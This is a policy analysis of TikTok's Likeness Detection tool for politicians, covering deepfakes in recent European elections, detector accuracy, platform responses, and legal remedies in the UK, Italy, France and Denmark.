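The public case for Likeness Detection comes almost entirely from TikTok, mainly from Scapolo's remarks in London. Kitson's article goes further, but it should not count as an independent endorsement. Kitson writes that the tool "is seen as a crucial defensive measure" against deception with AI without saying who sees it that way, and mentions a wave of deepfake campaigns against European elections without giving an example.

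YouTube made a fuller case for such tools with its March 2026 pilot for politicians and journalists, though it too was promoting its own product. YouTube's Leslie Miller told reporters that people in public life face an especially high risk of being impersonated with AI, according to Axios. YouTube wrote in its announcement that people at the centre of public debate "need reliable tools to protect their identities". It argued that a fake of an official or reporter harms the people who rely on them for information, as well as the person shown. This argument applies equally to TikTok's tool, whether or not an election is near.

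Miller also used the occasion to promote the NO FAKES Act, a proposed US law that would make platforms act quickly when people ask them to take down AI-made copies of themselves. YouTube supports the bill, and Miller called it a "critical blueprint" for the United States and the rest of the world. The reports of TikTok's launch don't mention a comparable proposal from TikTok. Backing a legal deadline for takedowns gives politicians something firmer than a promise to review their reports, although it commits YouTube to little until Congress passes the bill.

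### The doubts

Chen made the most direct criticism of TikTok's launch, writing that nobody has measured how the tools perform "under sustained electoral pressure" and that automated detection has trouble with false information that depends on context. The first point is strong, because TikTok could answer it by publishing figures and hasn't. The second applies less to Likeness Detection, because the software only has to find the face, while the politician and TikTok's staff judge the context. Chen also credits the checking page with giving users a concrete way to examine a file.

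In July 2026, before the launch, Biometric Update complained that TikTok's message about AI "blurs the line between creativity and security". It contrasted TikTok's promotion of AI transparency and likeness detection with regulators' scrutiny of the machine learning TikTok uses to estimate people's ages. The criticism also applies to the November launch, since TikTok offers tools for both making and detecting AI videos. It is a reason to check TikTok's promises, but it doesn't show that the detection fails.

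Well before Likeness Detection launched worldwide, the British committee chair Chi Onwurah criticised TikTok's plan to replace human moderators with AI, saying the technology "just isn't reliable or safe enough to take on work like this", the radio station LBC reported. TikTok says its safety teams decide what happens to a politician's report, so for now her objection applies only to the automated search. It would also apply to those decisions if software made them.

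None of the seven reports raises the obvious question of what TikTok does with the face data of politicians who enrol, though TikTok had to address that subject during the US test in July, when Net Influencer covered it. Kitson and Zakon i Biznes mention privacy safeguards only for files that people upload to the checking page.

None of the reports discusses whether politicians might use the tool against satire, either. YouTube addressed this in March, saying that it allows parody and satire and that a request doesn't guarantee removal. TikTok's written rules also leave room for satire, but the launch coverage didn't mention this.

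The only outside comment in Axios' report on YouTube's pilot came from Axios' technology policy reporter, Ashley Gold. She noted that President Trump had signed a law in 2025 against non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes. She thought a broader American law on deepfakes or election labels would be much harder to pass, and unlikely before the November 2026 midterm elections. In the United States, voluntary tools were therefore filling a gap left by Congress. The EU already had labelling rules when TikTok launched its tool there, so European journalists could ask the company more specifically what the tool would catch that those rules would miss.

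## Would the tool catch the fakes seen in recent elections?

Likeness Detection is most likely to catch a fake that shows the candidate's own face. Several well-known election fakes in Europe did, but others used only a cloned voice or showed people who don't exist. All of them appeared before TikTok offered the tool in Europe, so the comparisons here assume that it was available and that the politician had already enrolled.

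| Fake | Platform | Known reach | Time to removal | Politician's face shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catherine Connolly "withdraws", Ireland, October 2025 | Facebook, X, YouTube | Almost 30,000 views on Facebook | Almost 12 hours on Facebook | Yes, AI-made |
| Michal Šimečka "discusses fraud", Slovakia, September 2023 | Facebook, Instagram, chain emails | At least 130,000 on the two platforms | Unknown | No AI-made face, only a faked voice |
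| Young women call for "Polexit", Poland, December 2025 | TikTok | About 200,000 views | Up to 17 days | No, the women were invented |
| Péter Magyar "plans pension cuts", Hungary, October 2025 | Facebook | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, AI-made |
| Ursula von der Leyen phones Magyar, Hungary, early 2026 | Facebook | Over 1.5 million views | Unknown | Yes, AI-made |
| Fake news reports about Magyar, Hungary, early 2026 | TikTok | 385,000 views | Unknown; banned by 20 March | Yes, but in real footage |

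### Fakes that showed the candidate

The Irish video is the closest to what TikTok says the tool is for. Three days before the presidential election of 24 October 2025, a fake news bulletin began to spread. It showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, announcing her withdrawal. The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) describes AI versions of two journalists from the public broadcaster RTÉ, one of whom told viewers the election was cancelled. An account called RTÉ News AI posted the video on Facebook.

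If Connolly and the two journalists had enrolled, the tool could have alerted all three to a copy on TikTok. The Irish Post reports that earlier videos from the same account, which faked other RTÉ journalists, had stayed online for days. Alerts to those journalists might have exposed the account before it posted anything about Connolly, which is a good reason to offer such tools to reporters too.

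But the reports place the video on Facebook, X and YouTube, not TikTok. The Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* says people could still watch it on X after Meta removed it, and RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election* found similar videos on YouTube on the Wednesday morning. A search of TikTok wouldn't have found any of these videos.

A faster alert might not have changed much on Facebook either. Ireland's Electoral Commission told the Irish Examiner that it learned of the video on Tuesday evening and immediately asked the platforms for an urgent review. Meta removed the account on Wednesday. The video was online for almost 12 hours, so much of that time was probably after the commission's request.

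In Hungary, the people posting the fakes were often famous. Komuves (2025) reports in *Hungary's opposition leader to file criminal complaint over alleged deepfake video* that Balázs Orbán, a senior aide to then prime minister Viktor Orbán, posted a 38-second video in which the opposition leader Péter Magyar appeared to call pensions too generous. The video had no AI label, and Magyar announced a criminal complaint the next day. An alert would have been of little benefit to him, because one of the best-known people in the government had published the video. The tool would be more useful for catching fakes from obscure accounts.

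The tool would also have alerted Magyar to videos that hardly anyone could mistake for real. In one, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, phones Magyar and orders him in Hungarian to send money to Ukraine. Viktor Orbán posted it on Facebook, where it passed 1.5 million views, according to OECD's *Hungarian PM Posts AI-Generated Deepfake Video, Prompting EU Warning* (2026). EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), a briefing from a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, says the Hungarian fact-checkers at Lakmusz decided not to check the video because it was so obviously artificial. The briefing puts the pension video in a much smaller group of realistic fakes. A face search would match both videos, so Magyar's staff would have to decide which was worth reporting.

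Some videos mix real and artificial footage. Magyar had taken a cardboard cutout of Viktor Orbán on stage at rallies. Telex's *Fidesz's campaign levels up* (2025) describes a video that added an AI-made sequence of Magyar smashing the cutout. A television host from the governing party, Fidesz, introduced it as AI-generated, but the party's parliamentary group then posted an edited excerpt without that disclosure. To send an alert about a clip like this, TikTok would have to detect that a few seconds of an otherwise genuine recording were fake.

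### Voices, invented people and ordinary editing

The Slovak fake is much harder for a face search to catch. Two days before Slovakia's September 2023 parliamentary election, an audio recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to discuss electoral fraud with the journalist Monika Tódová. Somebody had assembled it from other recordings and edited it with AI. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* quotes an AFP fact-checker's finding that more than 100,000 people had seen it on Facebook and at least 30,000 on Instagram. It also spread by chain email, with a transcript.

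The recording circulated inside a video, according to IPI's *Deepfake audio of Denník N journalist offers worrying example of AI abuse*. If that video had appeared on TikTok with a photograph of Šimečka, the tool might have matched his face, but only if TikTok had first recognised a genuine photograph with a faked voice as AI content. If the video had shown no face, only the unconfirmed voice search could have helped.

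The women who called on Poland to leave the EU were AI-generated and did not depict real people, so there was nobody who could enrol in the tool. They appeared on a TikTok account called Prawilne_Polki, which had posted unrelated videos in English until 13 December 2025. Galka Reczko (2025), in *AI-generated videos showing young and attractive women promote Poland's EU exit*, reports 200,000 views and nearly 20,000 likes within two weeks. The account had disappeared by 30 December, after complaints from organisations and individual users.

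Poland's government blamed Russia, partly because some of the speech contained Russian syntax, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland calls for EU action against AI-generated TikTok videos calling for Polexit* (2025). Analyst Aleksandra Wójtowicz told Galka Reczko that it wasn't clear who was responsible. In *Request to initiate proceedings concerning the TikTok platform* (2025), deputy minister Standerski asked the Commission to open a DSA case. None of the videos used a politician's likeness, though they were as political as anything in the Irish campaign.

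Hungary's 2026 campaign had invented people on a much larger scale. *Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary's Orbán* (Lee and Roache, 2026) identified 34 anonymous TikTok accounts whose videos had received about 10 million views. Of those accounts, 22 were created on two days in January. In some of the videos, toddlers, vegetables and talking animals attacked Magyar. In others, the speaker was an AI version of Johnny Depp or Leonardo DiCaprio. If the tool had covered those videos, any alert would have gone to the actors, since Magyar wasn't in them.

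One account posted six fake news reports in which an AI-made presenter and invented experts discussed Magyar's supposed anger problem. The tool might have caught these reports even though the clips of Magyar were real. If TikTok had recognised the presenter as AI-made and then compared every face in the video, it would have found Magyar's. He could then have reported the video as AI content that misleads people about real events.

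A match like that could also lead TikTok to a larger operation. Lakmusz's *The Matryoshka's operation has been activated* describes 17 TikTok channels in which a young girl, an elderly professor and a football fan spread messages against Magyar's party, Tisza. Another character was Magyar himself under a "truth serum". The tool could have alerted him to the truth serum videos, and TikTok could have used his report to look for the channels with invented speakers. Investigators would have had to find those channels, because the tool would not have alerted Magyar to them.

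By the last week of the campaign, Lakmusz had counted at least 63 TikTok accounts, 17 Facebook pages and 3,000 videos, it reported in *A very busy week with political ads worth 2 million forints*. TikTok deleted accounts one at a time, but new ones replaced them, and the Facebook pages continued almost undisturbed.

Many misleading videos are made without AI. Fidesz's youth wing cut the beginning off a sentence by the Tisza politician Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi so that he seemed to support bringing back conscription, when he had said the opposite. EDMO calls this kind of manipulative editing the most important technique in the governing side's disinformation. A tool that searches AI-generated content would probably not flag such a clip, even though it contains the politician's face and voice.

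### How many alerts would be right?

Detectors generally do worse on videos from social media than on the collections researchers use to develop them. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of how well software separates fakes from genuine files, openly available detectors scored about 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as trained forensic analysts.

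These results don't show how accurate TikTok's own software is. TikTok can also use information that an outside detector lacks, such as its watermark, a file's Content Credentials and the behaviour of the account. But video generators have improved since 2024, and a detector has to keep up with them.

Lee and Roache ran the six fake Hungarian news reports through the commercial detector Hive, which rated the presenter as AI-made with 100% certainty each time. That confidence supports their finding about those six videos, but it is weak evidence of how often Hive would be wrong across thousands of genuine political clips.

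Most videos of a well-known candidate are real, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more mistaken alerts than correct ones. Suppose a platform has 100,000 videos that show a candidate, 500 of them fake, and the system flags 90% of the fakes and 1% of the genuine videos. It would send 450 correct alerts and 995 mistaken ones, so only 31% of the alerts would be correct. The figures in this example, like those in the table, are assumptions.

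| Fakes found | Genuine videos wrongly flagged | Correct alerts | Mistaken alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 450 | 995 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 450 | About 100 | 82% |
| 60% | 10% | 300 | 9,950 | 3% |

In the first row's scenario, the tool would still be useful. A party leader's staff would get about 48 alerts a day over a 30-day campaign and could dismiss most of them quickly. In the third row's scenario, the tool would be nearly worthless because hardly anyone would keep checking the alerts. TikTok could therefore make the tool much more useful by reducing false alarms, even if it found no additional fakes.

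The 50 fakes that the system misses in the first row may include the most convincing ones, so they are a bigger worry than their number alone would make them.

### How often platforms label AI videos

In 2025 the publication Indicator tested platforms' AI labels by posting 516 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them. The test was well designed because the testers knew every post was AI-made and could count the failures. However, the test covered ordinary AI content, so the rate for fakes of politicians could differ.

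*Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* (O'Brien and Culloty, 2026) examined real posts from the Irish presidential campaign. The researchers' organisation, EDMO Ireland, looked for content that broke the platforms' rules and reported it through the EU's rapid response system. An analyst trained in digital forensics assessed each suspected AI item before EDMO Ireland reported it. The organisation reported 26 AI items, some for lacking a label and others for impersonating candidates.

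They found no evidence that any platform had scanned for AI content and labelled it in advance. After the reports, YouTube acted on eight of nine items, usually by adding a label, and TikTok acted on five of ten. Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn acted on none of their seven. We can't calculate an overall labelling rate from these figures, because posts that a platform had already labelled or removed were less likely to end up in the sample. But most of the AI items were of poor quality, so the platforms did miss obvious cases.

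A label doesn't always limit an account's audience, and some viewers may not see it. Polskie Radio's *AI-generated videos promote 'Polexit' to young Polish audiences* (2025) reports that TikTok had labelled the first of the Polish videos as AI-generated, but that the account still found a large audience. Telex found that the AI label on one of Balázs Orbán's Facebook videos was visible in the mobile app but not in a web browser.

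### What happens after a report

The Irish study is also the best recent evidence of how TikTok might respond when a politician reports a video. TikTok acted on 27 of the 50 items it received and took six hours on average, faster than any other platform in the study. Seven of the 27 were photographs of ballot papers, which are easy to judge because sharing them before the polls close is illegal in Ireland. Without those, TikTok acted on 20 of 43.

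TikTok's decisions were hard to predict. O'Brien and Culloty reported five TikTok posts with the same false claim, that the government had banned candidates from running. TikTok removed one, left the other four up, and couldn't explain the difference. It also removed some AI videos of politicians from one account but left others up, including one that showed a politician in handcuffs.

TikTok did better in Poland, at least on the overall numbers. *Reakcja platform społecznościowych na zgłoszenia w 2025 roku* (Kaczmarczyk, Popadiak and colleagues, 2026) covers the outcome of everything that NASK, a Polish state research institute, reported to platforms in 2025. TikTok removed 70% of about 1,770 items, compared with 40% at Facebook and 9% at Google's services. It rejected 27%, a figure that includes reports it hadn't answered within two weeks.

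Those numbers cover scams, medical falsehoods and fake profiles as well as politics. The platforms acted on election reports at a far lower rate in the first quarter of 2025, before Poland's presidential election, when NASK sent them 168 and they acted on 12. Kaczmarczyk and colleagues don't break this figure down by platform, so TikTok may have done better or worse than the rest.

They also conclude that TikTok had no effective way to detect and block deepfakes. Likeness Detection is meant to change that, but it won't help with another problem they describe. Profiles impersonating Prime Minister Donald Tusk stayed on TikTok after NASK had reported them. TikTok told NASK that it sometimes delays removing a post so it can watch the account and find others connected to it. This may be the right decision against a network like the Hungarian one, but it would be wrong when a candidate's faked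 withdrawal is spreading the day before a vote.

Delay can greatly increase the number of views a fake gets while it is spreading fast. If its total views double every hour, removing it after six hours instead of one means 32 times as many views. That rate is again an assumption, and no video can sustain it for long. If views arrive at a steady rate, the same delay means six times as many. The Connolly video got about 2,500 views an hour on average, so removing it after one hour might have prevented most of its audience from seeing it.

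TikTok did poorly at stopping false election content before publication in 2024. The campaign group Global Witness submitted 16 ads with election disinformation in Ireland before that year's European Parliament vote, and TikTok approved them all. TikTok replied that its software had flagged the ads but a human moderator had wrongly let them through. In October 2024 the group submitted eight ads with false claims about the US election, and TikTok approved four. TikTok said this was a mistake at the first stage of review. Global Witness withdrew its ads before anyone could see them, so these tests measured TikTok's checks on advertisers, not its response to reports.

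The more recent evidence from Hungary is mixed. After Lee and Roache shared a sample of the 34 accounts, TikTok banned them as part of a covert operation that it said it had already disrupted once. It also reported that in about four months it had removed four networks targeting Hungarian politics, including one that attacked Tisza. TikTok was clearly looking for these operations and acting on what it found. But one operation still returned after being disrupted and collected millions of views, so responding quickly to individual reports is not enough.

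### Have deepfakes changed votes?

There is no good evidence that a deepfake has decided a European election. People most often cite Slovakia, because Šimečka's party, Progressive Slovakia, lost. Robert Fico's *Smer* finished about 148,000 votes ahead. To have put *Smer* first, the recording would have had to move about 74,000 people directly from Progressive Slovakia to *Smer*. That is more than half of the 130,000 people known to have come across it on Facebook and Instagram. The recording also spread by email, so its true audience was larger, but an effect of that size is very unlikely.

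Researchers disagree about the Slovak case. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the recording played a key role in bringing out disenchanted voters, but calls its analysis speculative because the data are limited. *Beyond the deepfake hype* pays more attention to the circumstances in which the fake spread, including politicians' role in amplifying misinformation. The second approach seems more promising because Slovak voters had heard false claims about the election from many other sources.

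In experiments, Barari, Lucas and Munger presented invented political scandals to Americans as deepfake videos, sound recordings and text. The videos fooled many people, but no more often than the other formats did. If the same is true in Europe, a tool that searches for AI-made faces would address only one of several similarly effective ways to spread a lie.

Hungary has seen heavier use of AI fakes than any other EU country, and the party behind most of them lost the 2026 election. For *Hungary's 2026 Election*, Krekó, Demény and colleagues surveyed 1,000 adults by telephone in late March 2026. Of those surveyed, 73% had seen AI-generated content on social media, 37% said that manipulated content had fooled them at some point, and 90% considered such tools completely unacceptable in politics. Krekó and colleagues suggest that this disapproval helps explain why the campaign failed, along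 with a trusted challenger and voters' fatigue with government disinformation.

We can't tell from the survey how many votes the fakes changed. Somebody who briefly believes a false video may learn the truth before voting, or may never have considered supporting the person in it. Fidesz might also have lost by more without its AI videos. Similarly, Connolly won easily in Ireland despite the false withdrawal, but the fake could still have lost her some votes.

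The Hungarian political scientist Botond Feledy told EDMO that people overestimate the effect of disinformation on a single election and underestimate how it divides a society and spreads conspiracy theories over many years. This is plausible, but the long-term effect is much harder to measure. If he is right, the 3,000 Hungarian videos matter more than one striking fake, and the fakes Likeness Detection can find are mostly the striking kind.

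A small effect could still matter in a close race. In the first round of France's 2002 presidential election, Jean-Marie Le Pen beat Lionel Jospin to a place in the run-off by fewer than 200,000 votes. If about one voter in 300 had switched from Le Pen to Jospin, Jospin would have gone through instead.

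## Who should act against deepfakes of politicians?

Acting against a deepfake involves finding it, judging that it misleads voters and getting it labelled or removed. With Likeness Detection, the politician does much of the early work. Britain's election regulator is building a system that would search for deepfakes. Several countries have made some deepfakes illegal. Platforms are involved in every case because they control what stays on their services.

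### The politician in the video

Politicians know whether a video of them is genuine, but asking them helps only those who can enrol and have time to look.

It is unclear whether local candidates qualify for TikTok's tool. Kitson mentions politicians and government officials, and AFP adds accounts with large followings, but neither says whether a first-time town council candidate, who holds no office and may have few followers, counts as a politician. Spain will elect more than 60,000 local councillors in May 2027, so the question affects many candidates. YouTube largely avoids the problem by accepting almost any adult. TikTok could do the same, or accept anyone on an official list of candidates.

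Few videos show a council candidate, so the tool would probably send few alerts, and even a candidate with no staff could check them all. Countering a fake would be harder. A prime minister can deny it on the evening news, while a council candidate may have only a Facebook page and a weekly local paper, and few voters know the candidate well enough to doubt the video. The tool may therefore work best for well-known politicians, who need it least.

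### Britain's planned alert system

An election authority could alert candidates whether or not they use TikTok. The Electoral Commission, the independent body that oversees elections in the UK, is developing a system to do this. *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that the commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, described the plan at the Conservative Party's conference in October 2026. Software would analyse social media posts in real time and flag possible deepfakes. Staff would review these and notify the candidate or party about the serious ones, ideally within three hours of the first post. Rangarajan chose that limit because three hours is "the sort of time for it to go viral".

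Rangarajan did not mention an enrolment step, so a newcomer would presumably get the same alerts as a party leader. The Electoral Commission also looks for faked audio, which TikTok's tool may miss.

The Commission ran a pilot from April to June 2026, around the May elections in England, Scotland and Wales. According to Rangarajan, the software analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff found ten seriously misleading, and the Commission referred these to social media companies or the police. If each check took five minutes, one person could review all 147 posts in about 12 hours, so human review looks manageable.

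The figures don't show how many fakes the software missed, or how often the Commission met its three-hour target. Three million posts is also a small number for a national system. TikTok alone receives that many uploads worldwide in about 45 minutes.

Voters reported seeing far more AI content than the pilot's ten cases might suggest. The think tank Demos polled more than 2,000 voters in the month before the local elections, and 30% said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-made content about a candidate or politician, according to *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates* (Lepper, 2026). Both results could be right. People misjudge what is AI-made, and Demos's question would include obvious jokes about national politicians, while the Commission was looking for fakes meant to mislead voters about the electoral process or falsely depict candidates.

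The Commission can ask a platform to remove a video but can't compel removal. Asked in *Fighting the Fakes* (Eichler, 2026) about platforms that refuse, Rangarajan said the Commission's role was "not to police platforms". Yet in January 2026 the Commission was seeking legally enforceable takedown powers, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory's (2026) summary of a Guardian article. Eichler notes that wrongly flagging legitimate content as a deepfake could itself misinform people. Takedown powers would make such mistakes more serious, because voters may well trust a regulator's mistake more than a platform's.

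The main objection to making the state responsible for acting against deepfakes is that the people in power want to win the election. In Hungary, the prime minister and a senior aide posted some of the fakes themselves, so a government office would have been a poor judge of them. Britain's Electoral Commission is independent, although it ran its pilot with an innovation unit inside the Home Office.

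Clear public rules would help protect that independence. *Crisis response protocols*, a briefing from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, points out that the UK has no published protocol for incidents that could undermine an election. Such a protocol would set out how serious an incident must be to warrant a response, who decides, when candidates and the public are told, and how to keep the government out of the decision. The UK should have one before the alert system runs during a general election.

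Rangarajan isn't convinced that the Commission is the right body for the job either. He told the conference that others could do large-scale social media monitoring better, as long as the Commission could use the results.

### The British debate about a ban

Members of the House of Lords proposed banning AI-made fake videos and audio of politicians through the Representation of the People Bill, which would reform British election law. The government rejected the idea because it saw no "reliable" way of telling what is real online (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*). The bill was still at committee stage in the Lords in late November (Picton and Hawley, 2026, *Loose ends*), so peers can raise the ban again before the bill becomes law.

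Peers argued that the danger is real, and gaps in the law support their case. Ayesha Hazarika, a Labour peer, cited the deepfakes of Catherine Connolly withdrawing and the MP George Freeman defecting. Freeman went to the Metropolitan Police, who said the video didn't meet the legal test for a crime. Mortimer writes that the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on harmful online content, would probably cover only sexualised deepfakes of politicians. Freeman could try suing for defamation, but that is expensive, and the people behind such videos are often anonymous.

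Ministers were previously more confident about existing law. In May 2024 the previous government told the Lords that several offences, including foreign interference and false communications, already covered deepfakes meant to influence elections (Parallel Parliament, 2024). In January 2025 the current government said in a written answer that the Online Safety Act covers more than sexual deepfakes (UK Parliament, 2025). But the Act's main duties concern content that is already illegal, which doesn't help with a video like Freeman's. The false communications offence requires an intention to cause psychological or physical harm, and deceiving voters about a defection does not clearly show such an intention.

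Section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 comes closer. It forbids false statements about a candidate's character or conduct made to affect the result. It also forbids knowingly false claims that a candidate has withdrawn, if the aim is to help another candidate. A British version of the Connolly video might therefore already be illegal.

However, Full Fact's *Second reading briefing* says it is unclear whether a deepfake counts as a false statement under section 106. Full Fact wants the government to clarify this in guidance and, if necessary, amend the offence while protecting satire. It also wants campaigners to label material in which they have manipulated a politician's face or voice. Clarifying section 106 wouldn't have helped Freeman, because his seat wasn't up for election at the time.

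The government is right that detection is unreliable. In March 2026 a report it commissioned found that British deepfake detection technology was still at an early stage, according to MLex's *Companies offering deepfake detection tech still face hurdles, UK report finds* (2026). The government is trying to improve the technology. Its announcement *government leads global fight against deepfake threats* describes a four-day exercise in which more than 350 participants tried to identify real, fake and partly manipulated recordings.

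But this is a much better argument against automatic blocking than against a criminal offence. If the law made platforms block every deepfake of a politician, their software would also block some genuine footage. A court doesn't have to rely on software. Freeman could testify that he never defected, and investigators could look for the original files. In doubtful cases, the prosecution would fail.

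Parliament could also ban knowingly false recordings of candidates, however they are made, so that nobody would have to prove AI was used. The ban would also cover misleading edits, such as the Hungarian clip about conscription.

A ban's bigger weakness is that punishment comes late. In 2010 a British election court annulled Phil Woolas's election to Parliament over false statements about an opponent, six months after the vote. Rangarajan expects tracing a deepfake's makers to take weeks or months, if it is possible at all. The Commission's alert system therefore focuses on warning the candidate, regardless of who made the video.

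Freeman told the Commons that the law should protect all people from having their identity stolen, according to Parallel Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill*. He is right, because a teacher whose face appears in a fake has as good a claim to protection as a politician. But elections add a separate reason to act quickly, because voters deceived by a fake can't change their vote afterwards.

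### Laws in Italy, France and Denmark

Italy and France, two of the three countries that AFP linked to TikTok's launch, already have laws that could apply to a deepfake of a candidate. Denmark has proposed a broader right for everyone.

| Law | What it does | Effect on satire | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, deepfake offence | One to five years in prison for sharing a deceptive AI fake without consent and causing unjust harm | Obvious satire shouldn't count, because the fake must be able to deceive | In force since October 2025 |
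| France, 2018 law on false information | A judge can order a platform to stop false claims from spreading before a national election | Excludes parody | In force |
| France, criminal code | Up to two years in prison for posting an AI fake of someone online without consent | No offence if the use of AI is obvious or disclosed | In force since May 2024 |
| Denmark, right to one's likeness | Lets people object to realistic digital imitations of their face or voice | Exempts satire and parody, with limits | Proposed in 2025; not confirmed to be in force |

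Italy's offence covers deepfakes of anyone. Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim, but they can act on their own if the target is a public authority and the fake relates to its official functions. This could favour incumbents, since a minister might qualify while a challenger would have to file a complaint. Italy also raised the penalty for using deception involving AI to stop people voting or make them vote against their wishes. A fake announcement that polling has moved to Monday could fall under that rule.

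France's 2018 law is the only one of the four designed to work during a campaign. A candidate, a party, a prosecutor or anyone else with an interest in the matter can go to a judge, who has 48 hours to decide. For the presidential election, this procedure will be available from 1 January 2027.

The law applies only if the claim is clearly false and clearly likely to distort the vote, and people are spreading it deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. It may not cover a deepfake that ordinary users share because they believe it. In May 2019 a Paris court rejected an early attempt to use the law against a tweet by the interior minister, Christophe Castaner. The tweet exaggerated, but it referred to a real event, and the court saw no evidence of artificial spreading.

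The French criminal offence is easier to apply to a single video, but it won't produce a decision before polling day. People can stay within the law simply by saying clearly that the video is AI-made.

Denmark's proposal would put a person's control over their likeness into copyright law. The government won broad support for it in parliament in June 2025 and originally planned for it to take effect on 31 March 2026. Candidates shouldn't rely on it without confirmation that it did. The proposal answers Freeman's objection because it protects everyone, but a law based on consent needs a strong exception for satire, since few ministers would agree to be mocked.

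### What platforms can do, and the risk of letting them

TikTok can act before anyone complains, because every upload passes through its systems. It can stop recommending a suspicious video while a moderator reviews it, which does less damage than removal if the video is genuine. It can also search for copies, and TikTok says that when it identifies a misleading recording spreading elsewhere online, it tries to catch similar versions on its own platform. An early warning about a fake on Facebook, which Britain's alert system could supply, could therefore keep the fake from spreading on TikTok.

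The objection is that a private company then decides which political videos people see during a campaign. Rangarajan said the Electoral Commission thought it had seen signs of "algorithmic bias" in at least one British election. He meant a platform changing its recommendations at election time so that people see more posts from one political side. He didn't name the platform or give evidence, so this is only a suspicion. But the technology that lets a platform slow the spread of a deepfake would also let it limit posts from a party it dislikes, and Rangarajan said British law currently has no remedy for that.

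A platform's power is easier to accept if outsiders can check how the platform uses it. The EU's DSA generally requires a platform to tell people when it removes or demotes their post for breaking the law or its rules, and to explain why. If TikTok also published how often it slowed the spread of political videos before each election, and how many of those decisions it later reversed, voters could see whether one party's supporters fared worse than another's.

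### A minister reports a parody

Suppose that a week before an election in an EU country, a comedian posts a video of the transport minister dressed as a stationmaster and labels it as AI-made. In it, the minister announces that fares will rise by 40% to pay for new station clocks, and that any train more than 23 hours late will count as early. The real minister, who has enrolled in Likeness Detection, gets an alert and reports the video for impersonation.

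TikTok's moderator first has to decide what counts as impersonation. It makes more sense to ask whether the video passes the words off as real than whether the politician said them, because the second test would ban every AI parody of this kind. This video doesn't pass them off as real, because the joke is obvious and the label makes it clearer still. It also contains no endorsement, so TikTok should leave it up.

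YouTube would probably reach the same result through a different process. The minister could ask for removal on privacy grounds, but YouTube warns that "detection does not guarantee removal" and says it preserves parody and satire, even of world leaders. TikTok's page on AI content gives politicians fairly few grounds for a complaint, but it doesn't mention satire, so a comedian arguing against removal would find more support in YouTube's statement.

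Suppose a rival's supporter cuts out the clocks, the late trains and the label, and reposts only the announcement that fares will rise by 40%. TikTok should remove this version because it misleads people about a real policy. But a search for similar versions could also match the comedian's original, which contains the same footage, so a moderator should watch each video in full before removing it.

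The hardest case would be a deadpan version by the comedian, with a small label and a joke that many viewers miss. The comments might show that the satire isn't evident, for example if hundreds of angry people ask when the fares go up. Even then, a prominent label would usually be better than removal, because it corrects the false belief and leaves the criticism of the minister online.

### How the comedian can appeal

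If TikTok removes the parody anyway, the DSA gives the comedian several ways to challenge the decision. TikTok must explain which rule the video broke and whether it used automated systems. The comedian has at least six months to complain to TikTok free of charge, and TikTok can't use software alone to decide the complaint.

The comedian can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, for little or no money. That body can't force TikTok to restore the video, but the comedian can still go to a court, which can.

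The minister's rights are less clear if TikTok leaves the video up. The DSA lets people challenge a platform's response to a notice about illegal content, but a report through Likeness Detection may only allege that the video breaks TikTok's own rules. The minister could avoid this uncertainty by reporting the video as illegal, but would then have to explain which law it breaks. Politicians also have some reason not to report every joke about them, because the DSA requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones.

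The biggest problem for the comedian is time. The DSA requires TikTok to handle complaints in a "timely" way but sets no deadline. An independent body normally has 90 days to answer one. If it received a complaint on 4 April 2027, a week before the earliest possible date for the first round in France, it could answer as late as 3 July. By then the new president would have been in office for weeks. During campaigns, TikTok should have a different moderator review removals of political satire within a day.
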